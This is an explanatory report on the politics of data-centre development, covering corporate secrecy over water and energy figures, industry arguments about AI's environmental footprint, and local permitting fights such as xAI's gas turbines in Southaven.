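In Heatmap's *Load-Bearing*, a podcast about data-centre development, the former federal energy regulator Allison Clements says that officials and developers have often settled a project's location, power supply and tax break, and who pays for what, before its first local meeting. TJ Ciccone, a vice president at Oracle, defends the system, saying that almost every project goes through a public process that reveals all the relevant information. The process does reveal a lot, but officials who have spent months negotiating a deal are less likely to reconsider it. In Boyd County, Kentucky, where the cloud company TeraWulf hopes to build a 285-acre campus, much of the anger at a three-hour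 meeting was about how long officials had known about the project.

### Google's water in The Dalles

In September 2021 Mike Rogoway, a reporter at The Oregonian, asked The Dalles, a city in northern Oregon, how much water it had supplied to Google, which runs data centres there. The settlement that ended the resulting dispute, *City of The Dalles v. Advance Local Media Settlement and dismissal* (2022), describes his request as concerning water supplied in 2020 to "Design LLC, an industrial water user". A search of the city's accounts for Google's name might have missed the company's water use.

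The region was in a long drought, and the city was making a water deal with Google. Deschutes River Alliance's *The Dalles sues to keep Google's water use a secret* reports that residents and farmers feared the deal would strain the supply. The city refused Rogoway's request for the figures. Its attorney told the council that they were a valid trade secret, and the city said an NDA with Google prevented it from releasing them.

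*Google uses a lot of water in Oregon's city of The Dalles*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose lawyer represented The Oregonian, reports that the county's district attorney reviewed the refusal and found that the city hadn't shown the figures to be a trade secret. The district attorney ordered their release, and the city then sued Rogoway and the newspaper to keep them secret. Google had agreed to pay the city's legal bills.

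Richard Mays, the mayor, said Google worried that competitors would learn how it cools its servers. Google changed its mind, and Mays told The Oregonian that this was why the city stopped fighting disclosure, according to KNKX (2022). In December 2022, after a 13-month fight, the city agreed to release ten years of figures on Google's water use and to disclose later years on request. The figures showed that its use had nearly tripled in five years and now made up more than a quarter of the city's total.

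Google then said it would stop treating site-level water figures as trade secrets at any of its US data centres. The lawsuit very probably caused this change. Google had been paying to defend the opposite position until shortly before, the figures made it look worse, and the new policy covered places where nobody had sued. Google has kept to the policy and now publishes water withdrawals for each municipality, but disclosure doesn't seem to have reduced its water use, which has kept rising company-wide.

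### How Europe's site figures became confidential

The European Union's revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 told member states to make larger data centres publish information about their energy, water, waste heat and renewable power, except where the law protects it as a trade secret. The directive also created a European database that would show the public only combined figures.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to the database every year. They must give the data centre's name, owner and location, its total energy use, the share that goes to the computers, its water input, and its use of renewable energy and reuse of waste heat. If the public could see these records, Europe would have a site-level account of the industry that no American law provides.

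Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced why the public can't see figures for individual data centres. The Commission's December 2023 draft said the data would be published in aggregated form but did not make each site's figures confidential, so a resident or journalist could still have requested them under freedom-of-information rules. During the consultation that winter, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed the same article to close this route. The final regulation of March 2024 contains it almost word for word. Article 5(5) requires the Commission and governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres".

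The matching text leaves little doubt about where the article came from, but lobbying may not fully explain why the Commission adopted it. The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its proposal. *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, an analysis by British barristers at Landmark Chambers, notes that the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and rejected other changes that Microsoft and DigitalEurope requested.

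Microsoft argued for secrecy on the grounds that electricity and data-traffic figures would show competitors where demand was strongest, and that bandwidth figures would show attackers how much traffic they needed to overwhelm a site. Microsoft and DigitalEurope also said they were worried about requests from NGOs as well as competitors. *Copy, paste, govern*, by AlgorithmWatch, one of the groups behind the research, concludes that the companies wanted to hinder local opposition. The mention of NGOs supports this, since campaigners aren't competitors or hackers. But the companies may have had an innocent reason to mention them, because anything an NGO obtains can soon reach a competitor.

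According to people close to the matter, the Commission itself worried that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. But even with confidentiality guaranteed, operators had reported data for only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, by April 2026, although the law required them to report. Fewer might have reported without the guarantee. The Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable, so if the bad data are spread evenly, it has trustworthy figures for about 29% of eligible sites.

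The clause may also be unlawful. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information, lets governments protect commercial secrets but requires them to weigh the public interest in disclosure. Landmark Chambers cites an EU court ruling that authorities must do this in each case, and a finding against Slovakia, which had declared whole categories of nuclear information confidential. Article 5(5) treats information about data centres in much the same way. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to delete it.

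Journalists at Lighthouse Reports then tested the clause by requesting the full set of indicators in all 27 member states. In *Data Centre Silence* (2026), the newsroom says it met a "wall of silence". In September 2026 it complained to the committee that oversees the treaty. The committee was due to decide in November whether to admit the complaint, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use*.

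### The European label and its limits

On September 21, 2026, the Commission adopted a public rating scheme for data centres. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's account of the July draft, explains that each site will get a grade from A to G on two ratios. Power usage effectiveness is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Water usage effectiveness is litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. The labels will also cover energy sources, flexibility for the grid and readiness to reuse waste heat. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027. In the March draft, described by the law firm Philip Lee, everything not shown on the label stayed confidential.

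A town can't work out from these ratios alone, or from Amazon's efficiency figure, how much water a site will take. A data centre running 100 megawatts of computers all year at 0.10 litres per kilowatt-hour would get an A for water and use about 88 million litres. One running a single megawatt at 1.05 litres would get a G and use about 9 million litres, less than a ninth as much.

The industry objects to the label for different reasons. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, says that the scheme applies the same criteria in Finland and southern Spain, and that pursuing a better water grade could push operators towards cooling that uses more electricity (Peters, 2026, *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). Both complaints have merit, because cooling is harder in hot climates and chillers use less water but more electricity. Publishing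 each site's total water and electricity use would help readers judge the trade-off, but the association's statement doesn't ask for that.

The European Parliament and the member states had two months to object to the scheme. The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until December 14 and plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*. Limits on operators are less certain than labels. A draft leaked in November would not impose new green commitments on data centres, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

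Companies have also lobbied for faster permits in Europe. Schmidt and Joyner obtained a document showing that Microsoft met an EU official in late October 2025 and called for "capping deadlines" in permitting. In December the Commission proposed hard response deadlines for authorities and a 90-day cap on community consultation for major projects, including many of the largest data centres. The evidence of influence is weaker than for Article 5(5), because nobody has found matching text, Amazon was lobbying publicly for the same thing, and the Commission was already trying to cut paperwork for business generally.

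### Secrecy bills in the American states

Lawmakers in more than a dozen US states introduced bills to stop public bodies from signing NDAs for large data centres, but by August 2026 only Delaware's legislature had passed a data-centre transparency measure, according to Miller (2026), *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. Miller attributes much of the difficulty in passing such bills to opposition from business groups.

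Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) reported that Governor Ron DeSantis pushed for strict transparency rules and the Senate was willing to pass them, but the House wasn't. The final law doesn't ban NDAs with state agencies, and it lets companies that want to build or expand in Florida keep their plans secret for a year. The record doesn't establish that lobbying changed the House's position. Legislators who compete with other states for investment may want confidentiality for their own reasons, and so may local officials. Wisconsin Watch's *Local data center critics praise Microsoft's pledge to stop using NDAs* (2026) notes that critics have focused less on the local governments that sign these agreements than on the companies.

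Some governments are trying to require earlier disclosure without banning confidentiality. Pima County, Arizona, now requires every NDA to expire, and all details to be made public, 90 days before a public body votes, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Companies there can still negotiate for land in private before the NDA expires. A New York proposal summarised by the North Dakota Legislature would make developers disclose a data centre's expected energy and water use and hold a hearing in the host community with 30 days' notice.

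Developers have started organising too. Chris Crosby, who runs the data-centre builder Compass, told Clements that his company had founded an industry group, Infrastructure for America, with its competitors QTS, Vantage and Digital Realty. He wants it to set standards on issues such as noise and light pollution. Crosby called all the concerns residents raise justifiable, but complained that opponents had made any one community's problems look like every community's. Compass used to finish checking a site before it began explaining the project to residents, but Crosby says it now does both at once.

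### Whether the reasons for secrecy hold up

Competition is a weak reason to keep water use secret. Google spent more than a year helping to keep one city's water figures from its rivals, then began publishing such figures, and its electricity use has kept growing quickly. An annual water total also reveals little about a site's cooling design, because it depends on the site's size and weather as well as its equipment. Google might not notice or admit that a rival had gained from its data, but serious harm would have given it good reason to stop publishing.

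Electricity use is more sensitive, because it shows how much computing a company has in one place. Microsoft made this argument to the Commission in early 2024. Its decision to publish site-level figures in 2026 suggests that it no longer considers the risk serious, or that it values the goodwill more. It also publishes figures for its Italian data centres. Microsoft's *EU Energy Efficiency Datacenter Disclosure* cites the directive and an Italian law that requires publication. The EU clause stops the Commission and governments from releasing what is in the database, but the Italian case suggests that a government can still make operators publish their own figures.

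AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the trade group Bitkom have lobbied in Germany to class site-level information as a business secret, citing the need to match EU rules. The industry had itself proposed the relevant clause in those rules.

Security is a good reason to hide some of the data. An attacker could use figures on a site's bandwidth or hourly traffic, but it's hard to see how anyone could use its annual water consumption. The Commission could have kept figures like bandwidth secret and released those like water consumption. As Landmark Chambers notes, the Commission didn't rely on the treaty's exception for public security.

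The risk of driving up land prices can justify secrecy only until the purchase is complete, so it can't explain why The Dalles withheld figures for a data centre that had been running for years.

Secrecy now slows some projects down, though companies say they need confidentiality to build quickly. David Tolson, who runs the developer DBT Data, said at a Bisnow event that his company had won support in a community that rejected five earlier projects because their developers would not disclose the occupant and other details. He was advertising his own firm, but other developers also want NDAs to end, because they have to face residents while their tenants stay anonymous.

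Among the large companies, Microsoft has done the most to reduce secrecy. In March 2026 it announced that it would stop using NDAs with local governments and terminate existing ones. It may pay more for land as a result. Under *Putting communities first*, Microsoft will still try to keep trade secrets such as detailed building specifications out of public records where the law allows, and it will handle questions about old records case by case. When a Microsoft official discussed the pledge at a legislative hearing in Ohio, representatives of Google, Amazon and Meta declined to match it and said NDAs remained necessary.

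The last objection is that separate state rules would make companies report the same facts in different ways. That is a real burden, and a single standard would remove it. Axios reported that Amazon's sustainability chief has called for one. The closest existing example is the EU's reporting scheme, which uses one set of definitions across 27 countries. DigitalEurope, a lobby group that includes Amazon, asked for the scheme's site-level results to be kept secret. Membership doesn't prove that Amazon wanted that amendment, but Amazon could settle the question by asking the Commission to repeal Article 5(5).

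## Arguments that change the question

Even when a company publishes how much electricity or water it uses, people can disagree about whether the amount matters. AI companies and their supporters make four main arguments for worrying less: each use of AI consumes very little, other activities use more, new data centres barely need water, and AI will cut more emissions than it causes. All four contain some truth, and a company can make them without changing anything it builds.

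### Tiny uses, growing totals

Andy Masley, a Washington writer who denies taking money from the industry, told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that he knew of no major researcher who had found that an individual's chatbot use adds up to a worrying amount of energy and water, compared with the other ways people use them. Figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) support his view. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of data centres' electricity. The per-query figures that Altman and Google published also support it.

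A grid planner needs to know total electricity use, which has kept rising even as each query uses less. The IEA estimates that the energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the tenfold reduction applied to all their work, they did about 15 times as much of it. The major providers reported only three times as many active users, so work per user would have grown about fivefold. The real increase is probably smaller, because old models and chips stay in service. But reasoning, video and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, and the IEA expects data centres' electricity consumption to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030.

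### Golf courses and human brains

In November 2025 the leaders of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, wrote in a Fox News opinion piece that data centres use less water than "America's golf courses" (Undark, 2025). This is true nationally. The country's 16,000 courses can each use 100,000 to 2 million gallons a day, or at least 1.6 billion together. Masley, quoted by Willison (2025), estimates that all US data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons a day in 2023, about 0.2% of the freshwater the country consumes. The Water Foundation cites a much higher estimate for power plants' water, but using it would raise the share only to about 0.5%.

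The comparison is somewhat persuasive regionally too. Arizona has more than 370 golf courses, and closing a few dozen of them would probably save more water than blocking one data centre. Sarah Porter, who directs a water policy centre at Arizona State University, told Axios that worries about water are largely a "substitute" for other worries about a fast-growing industry. If she is right, better water figures won't satisfy opponents of data centres.

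But a river basin runs short of water because of what people take from that basin. The Google data centre that used the most water in 2024, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day, more than the largest of those golf courses and 27 times as much as the smallest. A new data centre also adds to what existing users take. The coalition's comparison would be stronger if its members paid golf courses to give up as much water as the new data centres use.

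Companies can make the same argument about carbon. Data centres cause about 0.5% of the world's CO2 emissions from burning fuel, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. They are also one of the few sectors, along with road transport and aviation, whose emissions the agency expects to rise through 2030, at a time when most others need to fall.

Sam Altman said at an event in India in February 2026 that it also takes a lot of energy "to train a human", including about 20 years of food (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He argued that the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model and a grown person each use to answer a question, and that AI has probably caught up by that measure. For simple questions he is probably right. A person runs on roughly 100 watts of food energy, so ten minutes of thought takes about 17 watt-hours,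 or some 50 times Altman's figure for an average query.

But people eat whether or not they use ChatGPT, so a data centre's electricity use adds to the energy they get from food. By de Vries-Gao's upper estimate, AI drew 23 gigawatts in 2025, as much power as 230 million people get from food. Altman also called the question about AI's energy needs "fair" and said the world had to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power.

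### One restaurant's water

In June 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin would use about as much water in a year as a single restaurant, according to TechRadar. The site fills a closed cooling loop once and then recirculates the water. According to Lockwood, over 90% of the facility uses dry cooling, and the rest uses outside air and some evaporation. Nadella's argument differs from the one about golf because Microsoft has changed what it builds here.

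Critics said the plan did nothing for Microsoft's more than 500 existing data centres, according to Uko (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says new AI data centers use as little water annually*. Three weeks after Nadella's speech, two Microsoft executives, Priest and Solomon (2026), wrote in *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* that the fleet's average water use had fallen from 2.3 litres per kilowatt-hour in its first generation to 0.27 in 2025. Data centres in Virginia typically need water for about 10% of the year, and those in Phoenix for up to 40%. Priest and Solomon did not give the fleet's total water use.

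If a busy restaurant uses 6,000 gallons of water a day, the 13.3 million cubic metres that Microsoft reported withdrawing in its 2025 financial year would equal the use of about 1,600 restaurants, or roughly three for each data centre. That average is modest too. The better objections to Nadella's comparison are that Microsoft takes much of its water from dry places and that the power plants supplying its data centres also use water.

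Lockwood identifies Fairwater as a 450-megawatt project. If it ran at full power all year and the power plants supplying it used 3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, they would use about 12 billion litres, as much as 1,400 restaurants. Efficient gas plants need less water and solar panels almost none, so the true figure could be several times lower, but it would still be far more than one restaurant uses.

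Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote a study of data centres' water use at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Undark that he increasingly thinks off-site water shouldn't count, because people don't usually count it for other industries. That is a good reason to leave it out when comparing a data centre with a factory, but a weaker one when assessing dry cooling. Dry cooling saves water on site partly by using more electricity, and generating that electricity can use water elsewhere.

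### Where "5 to 10%" came from

The most ambitious argument is that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. In November 2023 two Google executives said that AI could mitigate 5 to 10% of global greenhouse gas emissions (Matias and Brandt, 2023, *Accelerating climate action with AI*). They relied on a report that Google had written with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which gave 2030 as the date and credited the estimate to "a 2021 BCG study" (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023, *Accelerating Climate Action with AI*).

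The study is an article on BCG's website, *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, by Degot, Duranton and colleagues. They introduced the range with the words "In our experience with clients" and gave no data set or method. They then calculated what it would amount to "if AI were applied to all emissions", which would include those from cattle and cleared forests. They didn't say that the cut would happen by 2030. In their two worked examples, a steelmaker cut its emissions by 3% and an oil and gas company by 1 to 1.5%, both below the range. They explained that the steelmaker had already made its operations more efficient, and they expected cuts of 5 to 10% across the steel industry as a whole.

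Other percentages in the 2023 report have different weaknesses. A Microsoft and PwC estimate of 4% covers only four sectors. The 15.9% figure is what executives in a Capgemini survey believed AI could achieve within five years.

In 2025 the IEA estimated more carefully that existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. That is four times what data centres would emit in its central case, so the world would need to achieve a quarter of the potential cut just to offset them. But the agency also wrote that there was "no momentum" towards widespread adoption and that the effect could be marginal. Its 2026 report found that the energy sector still wasn't making full use of AI, mainly for lack of digital skills. Economic growth from AI could also roughly cancel out its energy savings. The same report estimated that this growth could raise global energy demand by 1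 to 4% in 2035, while well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption.

### The review of climate claims

*The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) checked the evidence for 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. The claims came from eight prominent sources by the IEA, Microsoft, Google and a team including the economist Nicholas Stern. Of these claims, 26% cited a published academic paper, 29% cited corporate publications, and 36% cited nothing.

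Joshi also sorted the claims by type of AI. All but four concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as systems that forecast wind or read satellite images. The other four, all from a 2023 Microsoft document, concerned consumer generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. One was that Microsoft's coding assistant helps developers write code up to 55% faster. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

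The distinction between generative and traditional AI matters because generative AI accounts for most of AI's electricity use. In Schneider Electric scenarios cited by Joshi, it uses six to fourteen times as much as traditional AI in 2030. A company could therefore keep most of the benefits it advertises and build far fewer data centres. This conclusion is less certain than it was when Joshi collected the claims in autumn 2025, because general-purpose models increasingly write the software that does the forecasting and optimising.

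Joshi counted citations but didn't test whether the savings were real, so the review can't show that the other claims are false. Four of the eight sources came from Microsoft. Joshi classed generative models built for narrow tasks as traditional AI, did the same with 17 claims whose type was unclear, and left out the mathematical models behind the largest totals. Environmental groups commissioned the work, and a campaigner for one of them went further than Joshi. Khoo (2026) wrote in *The Great Green AI Hoax Machine* that 74% of the claims were "completely unproven", a figure that includes claims citing governments, NGOs and unpublished research.

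Some savings are real. BCG's steelmaker cut about 230,000 tonnes of CO2 a year and saved $40 million. The IEA estimates that better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy, and that better routes and driving can make vehicles 5 to 10% more efficient. Such savings are plausible because the owner pays the fuel bill and would notice if they didn't appear. Google's claim that its solar mapping tool would help partners avoid 6 million tonnes is much less convincing. Joshi found footnotes showing that Google counted all the emissions avoided by the rooftop panels, including panels that people might have installed without the tool.

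Even a proven saving wouldn't show that a data centre needs to burn gas, because software that reduces a steelworks' energy use runs equally well on wind power. Joshi estimates that Amazon, once a leader in buying renewable power, is seeking 64% fossil fuels for its new data-centre projects.

### When the critics were wrong

In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's residents. Masley questioned the figure, and Hao found that a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, which made the residents' use look a thousand times too small. Hao (2025) corrected the figure to 1.045 times the use of the roughly 88,000 residents.

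The corrected figure assumes that Google would draw the most water it could, 169 litres a second. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, put the true ratio at about 0.22, which implies that Google would take roughly a fifth of its allowance. Hao refused to guess how far below the maximum Google's use would fall, and pointed out that companies can seek larger allowances later, as Amazon did in Spain. Masley's figure is the better estimate of ordinary use, but a town deciding what to permit should go by the maximum, as Hao did. On either figure, the plan would have placed a serious demand on a region that had been in drought for more than a decade.

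Other errors have persisted after being corrected. DeSmog's *Big Tech Accused of AI ‘Greenwashing’* (2026) still repeated the guess that a ChatGPT query needs about ten times the computing power of a Google search, years after it first circulated. A more extreme rumour puts the water use of a query at 17 gallons, 200,000 times Altman's figure. If that were true, at 2.5 billion requests a day ChatGPT would use about a third as much freshwater as the United States consumes.

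Altman was right to call the rumour "totally insane", but he went on to dismiss the whole subject of water use. According to Business Today (2026), he said that "water is totally fake" because data centres had stopped cooling by evaporation. OpenAI has moved away from the method, but 56% of the world's data centres still use it in some form, according to an industry study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

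This suggests that companies answer weak criticism more readily than strong criticism, though nobody has counted their replies systematically. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all launched efforts to explain their water use within a few weeks of each other in 2026, when new cooling designs had given them something good to report. OpenAI and Anthropic still hadn't published their emissions. But companies did respond to the well-founded complaint about power bills, by promising money. They seem to respond when they have a good answer or when the public is angry enough, and neither has been true for carbon.

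### Telling a correction from an evasion

A reply to a complaint is relevant if it addresses the same harm, in the same place and at the same scale. Masley's correction of Hao was relevant because it concerned the same water in the same town. Nadella's restaurant comparison is relevant to someone worried about the local water supply in Mount Pleasant, where Fairwater is, but not to someone with the same worry in Phoenix. In The Dalles, Google's data centres came to use more than a quarter of the city's water, and comparing that with the water used by golf courses elsewhere would not answer the complaint.

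Critics can fail the test too, for example by blaming a student's chatbot questions for a drought. A company that points out this error of scale isn't evading the criticism.

Climate claims are harder to judge, because emissions have the same effect on the climate wherever they occur. The argument that AI will cut emissions is therefore about the right harm at the right scale, but it lacks evidence. A company could supply some by publishing measured savings next to its total emissions, with an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and by counting only savings that depend on the data centres it is defending.

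## Permits, lawsuits and local votes

A company can make environmental claims without anyone's consent, but it needs local approvals to open a data centre. It needs land with the right zoning, a grid connection, usually a water supply, and an air permit if it will burn much fuel on the site. Officials have far more freedom to refuse some of these than others.

In the United States, towns have the most freedom over zoning. Many large sites start out as farmland, so a council has to vote to rezone them, and councillors can vote no because residents dislike the noise or the size of the buildings. A city that runs its own water utility can decline to supply a project outside its limits, though the developer may get round this by cooling without evaporation. Officials have less discretion over air permits. The federal Clean Air Act requires a large new source of pollution to get a permit before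 construction begins, but an application that meets the emission limits normally succeeds however many neighbours object. Utilities generally have a duty to serve customers in their territory, so they rarely refuse a connection outright, but a developer may wait years for one. Installing turbines on the site avoids that wait and makes the air permit the main hurdle.

### How many projects local opposition stops

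The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The tracker found 48 in all of 2025, worth $156 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The average value of a contested project fell from about $3.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which suggests that opposition has spread from giant projects to more ordinary ones. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 between January and March.

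Far fewer projects were cancelled. Fortune's May article counts six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. The Water Foundation counts 20 for that quarter. If the lists cover the same projects, nearly three-quarters of the 75 were only delayed, though some may have been cancelled since.

The dollar figures are a weak measure of what opponents achieved. They count announced investment, some of which would never have happened for lack of power or tenants. 10a Labs sells the detailed data, so it benefits from attention to the totals. The totals also don't show how many developers moved their projects elsewhere, which would spare one town but leave the industry's electricity use unchanged.

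### Bans and ballot measures

A moratorium is a temporary halt to approvals, usually while officials write new rules. Lawmakers from both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states in early 2026. Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first one, according to Data Center Watch.

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones. In the industry's other 13 losses, voters presumably rejected proposals that would have helped a project. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected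 an extra review for certain developments.

Ohio held 21 of the votes. According to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans. Bonatesta counts only three full bans in Ohio, so the two sources classify the measures differently. A 25-megawatt limit rules out any site meant for training leading AI models, such as Microsoft's Fairwater project, which is 18 times that size.

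Measures like these mostly reach the ballot in towns where residents have already organised against a project, so the result doesn't mean that 40 towns in every 41 would vote no. Some of the questions were only advisory. But opposition extends beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

It is too early to tell whether the votes will change what companies build. Ohio has hundreds of municipalities, and a developer that Piqua turns away can apply in the next county.

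### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI opened its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines on trailers, which it ran for about a year without air permits. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. Opponents appealed, and in December the local air pollution board let the permit stand despite its members' doubts about gas turbines, according to Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI’s air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical* (2025).

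By then xAI had repeated the method just across the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second site, Colossus 2. On July 29, 2025, the state's environmental regulator told the company that its turbines would count as "mobile sources", which need no air permit, if they stayed on their trailers and left within 12 months. The first arrived three days later. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that such turbines need permits before they run. Nearly two weeks later, thermal drone footage showed xAI's turbines still running, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the legal groups suing xAI.

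xAI also applied for a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Hundreds of people came to a hearing in February 2026 to denounce it, and when the state's permit board met in March, no resident spoke in favour. The board approved the plant unanimously, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. xAI estimates that the plant could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year.

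The NAACP, the civil rights organisation, sued in April over the turbines that had no permit. It said at least 27 of them could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and it sought pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). On May 6 it asked the judge to shut the turbines down until xAI had permits. The plaintiffs argued in the request that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*).

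xAI kept adding turbines. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a July settlement between the state and an xAI subsidiary, lists 69 turbines with the date each arrived. Of these, 42 came after the board had approved the permanent plant, and 15 came after the NAACP's request for a shutdown. Their expected output adds up to about 1.7 gigawatts, so the fleet without permits had grown larger than the plant that was meant to replace it. Only 14 had the catalytic controls that could meet the permanent plant's limits. The rest relied on water, which cools the flame so that less nitrogen oxide forms.

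In the settlement, the state agreed that xAI had broken no Mississippi permitting rule. The settlement set a retirement date for every turbine and let 13 of them run for up to five months beyond the original 12 months. It also barred new turbines after July 15, the day the last two arrived.

In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the Southaven lawsuit against xAI, with support from Mississippi's governor and a senior Defense Department official (Route Fifty, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026). xAI warned that without the plant its chatbot, Grok, would "largely cease to function" (Benzinga, *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown*, 2026). In October it told an appeals court that the military relied on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026).

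On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but refused to let it end the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later, the government asked for a ruling that the NAACP can't proceed over the government's objection (Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026)). On October 30, Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She found that the turbines aren't exempt as mobile sources. She also found that the state's contrary view doesn't bind the court, although the state had "fairly notified" xAI of that view.

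The case hasn't yet stopped a turbine, and the court postponed the August hearing on a shutdown. xAI had removed 11 turbines by August 31, exactly the number the settlement required by then (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*). The settlement lets the other 58 stay until mid-December 2026, and 42 of them into 2027. In November the permit board reaffirmed its approval of the permanent plant (Mississippi Free Press, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

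Residents have also filed a proposed class action over the noise (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*), and the state may fine the company for alleged breaches of its water permits (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is adding two more data centres at Southaven.

The pressure led to emissions tests, reports every two weeks and a cap on new turbines. The retirement dates mostly restate the 12-month limit that xAI had accepted in 2025, so they are weak evidence that its conduct has changed. Brown's ruling may matter more to other companies that consider calling a power plant mobile.

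The size of the penalties helps explain why xAI didn't wait for a permit. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation every day, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $100 million a month. That is 8% of the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for computing at the Memphis site. Judges often impose less than the maximum. The permanent plant's permit took about seven months, and waiting for it would probably have cost xAI far more than the fines.

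### Google's cooling in Chile

Google's proposed data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, received environmental approval in 2020. The plan allowed it to draw up to 169 litres of water a second, or about 5.3 billion litres a year. Residents campaigned against it and challenged the approval. In February 2024 an environmental court partly revoked the permit because the assessment hadn't properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September Google said it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design.

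The court had reopened the assessment but hadn't told Google how to cool its servers. Google could have defended its water use with better studies, but it chose air cooling, which removed the main objection. It probably would not have done so without the campaign and the ruling. In Iowa, where it faced no such ruling, one of its data centres still consumed large amounts of water in 2024, though Iowa also has more water to spare than Santiago. Air cooling will probably raise the Santiago site's electricity use and emissions, but residents had good reason to prefer that to heavy water use.

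### Project Blue in Arizona

In 2025 the developer Beale Infrastructure proposed Project Blue, a large data-centre campus on county land outside Tucson. County records had linked the project to Amazon's cloud business. Pima County agreed to sell and rezone the land, but the plan depended on Tucson annexing the site and supplying water for cooling, most of it treated wastewater. After crowded public meetings, the city council voted unanimously against annexation in August.

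Some cancelled projects return in a changed form, as this one did. Within weeks, Beale proposed a closed-loop, air-cooled design for the same site that didn't need the city's water. In December 2025, state regulators approved the project's electricity contract. The council could only withhold water, and the developer changed only the part of the project that depended on it. The new design needs more electricity for cooling, so people who opposed Project Blue because of its power use may have ended up with a worse version.

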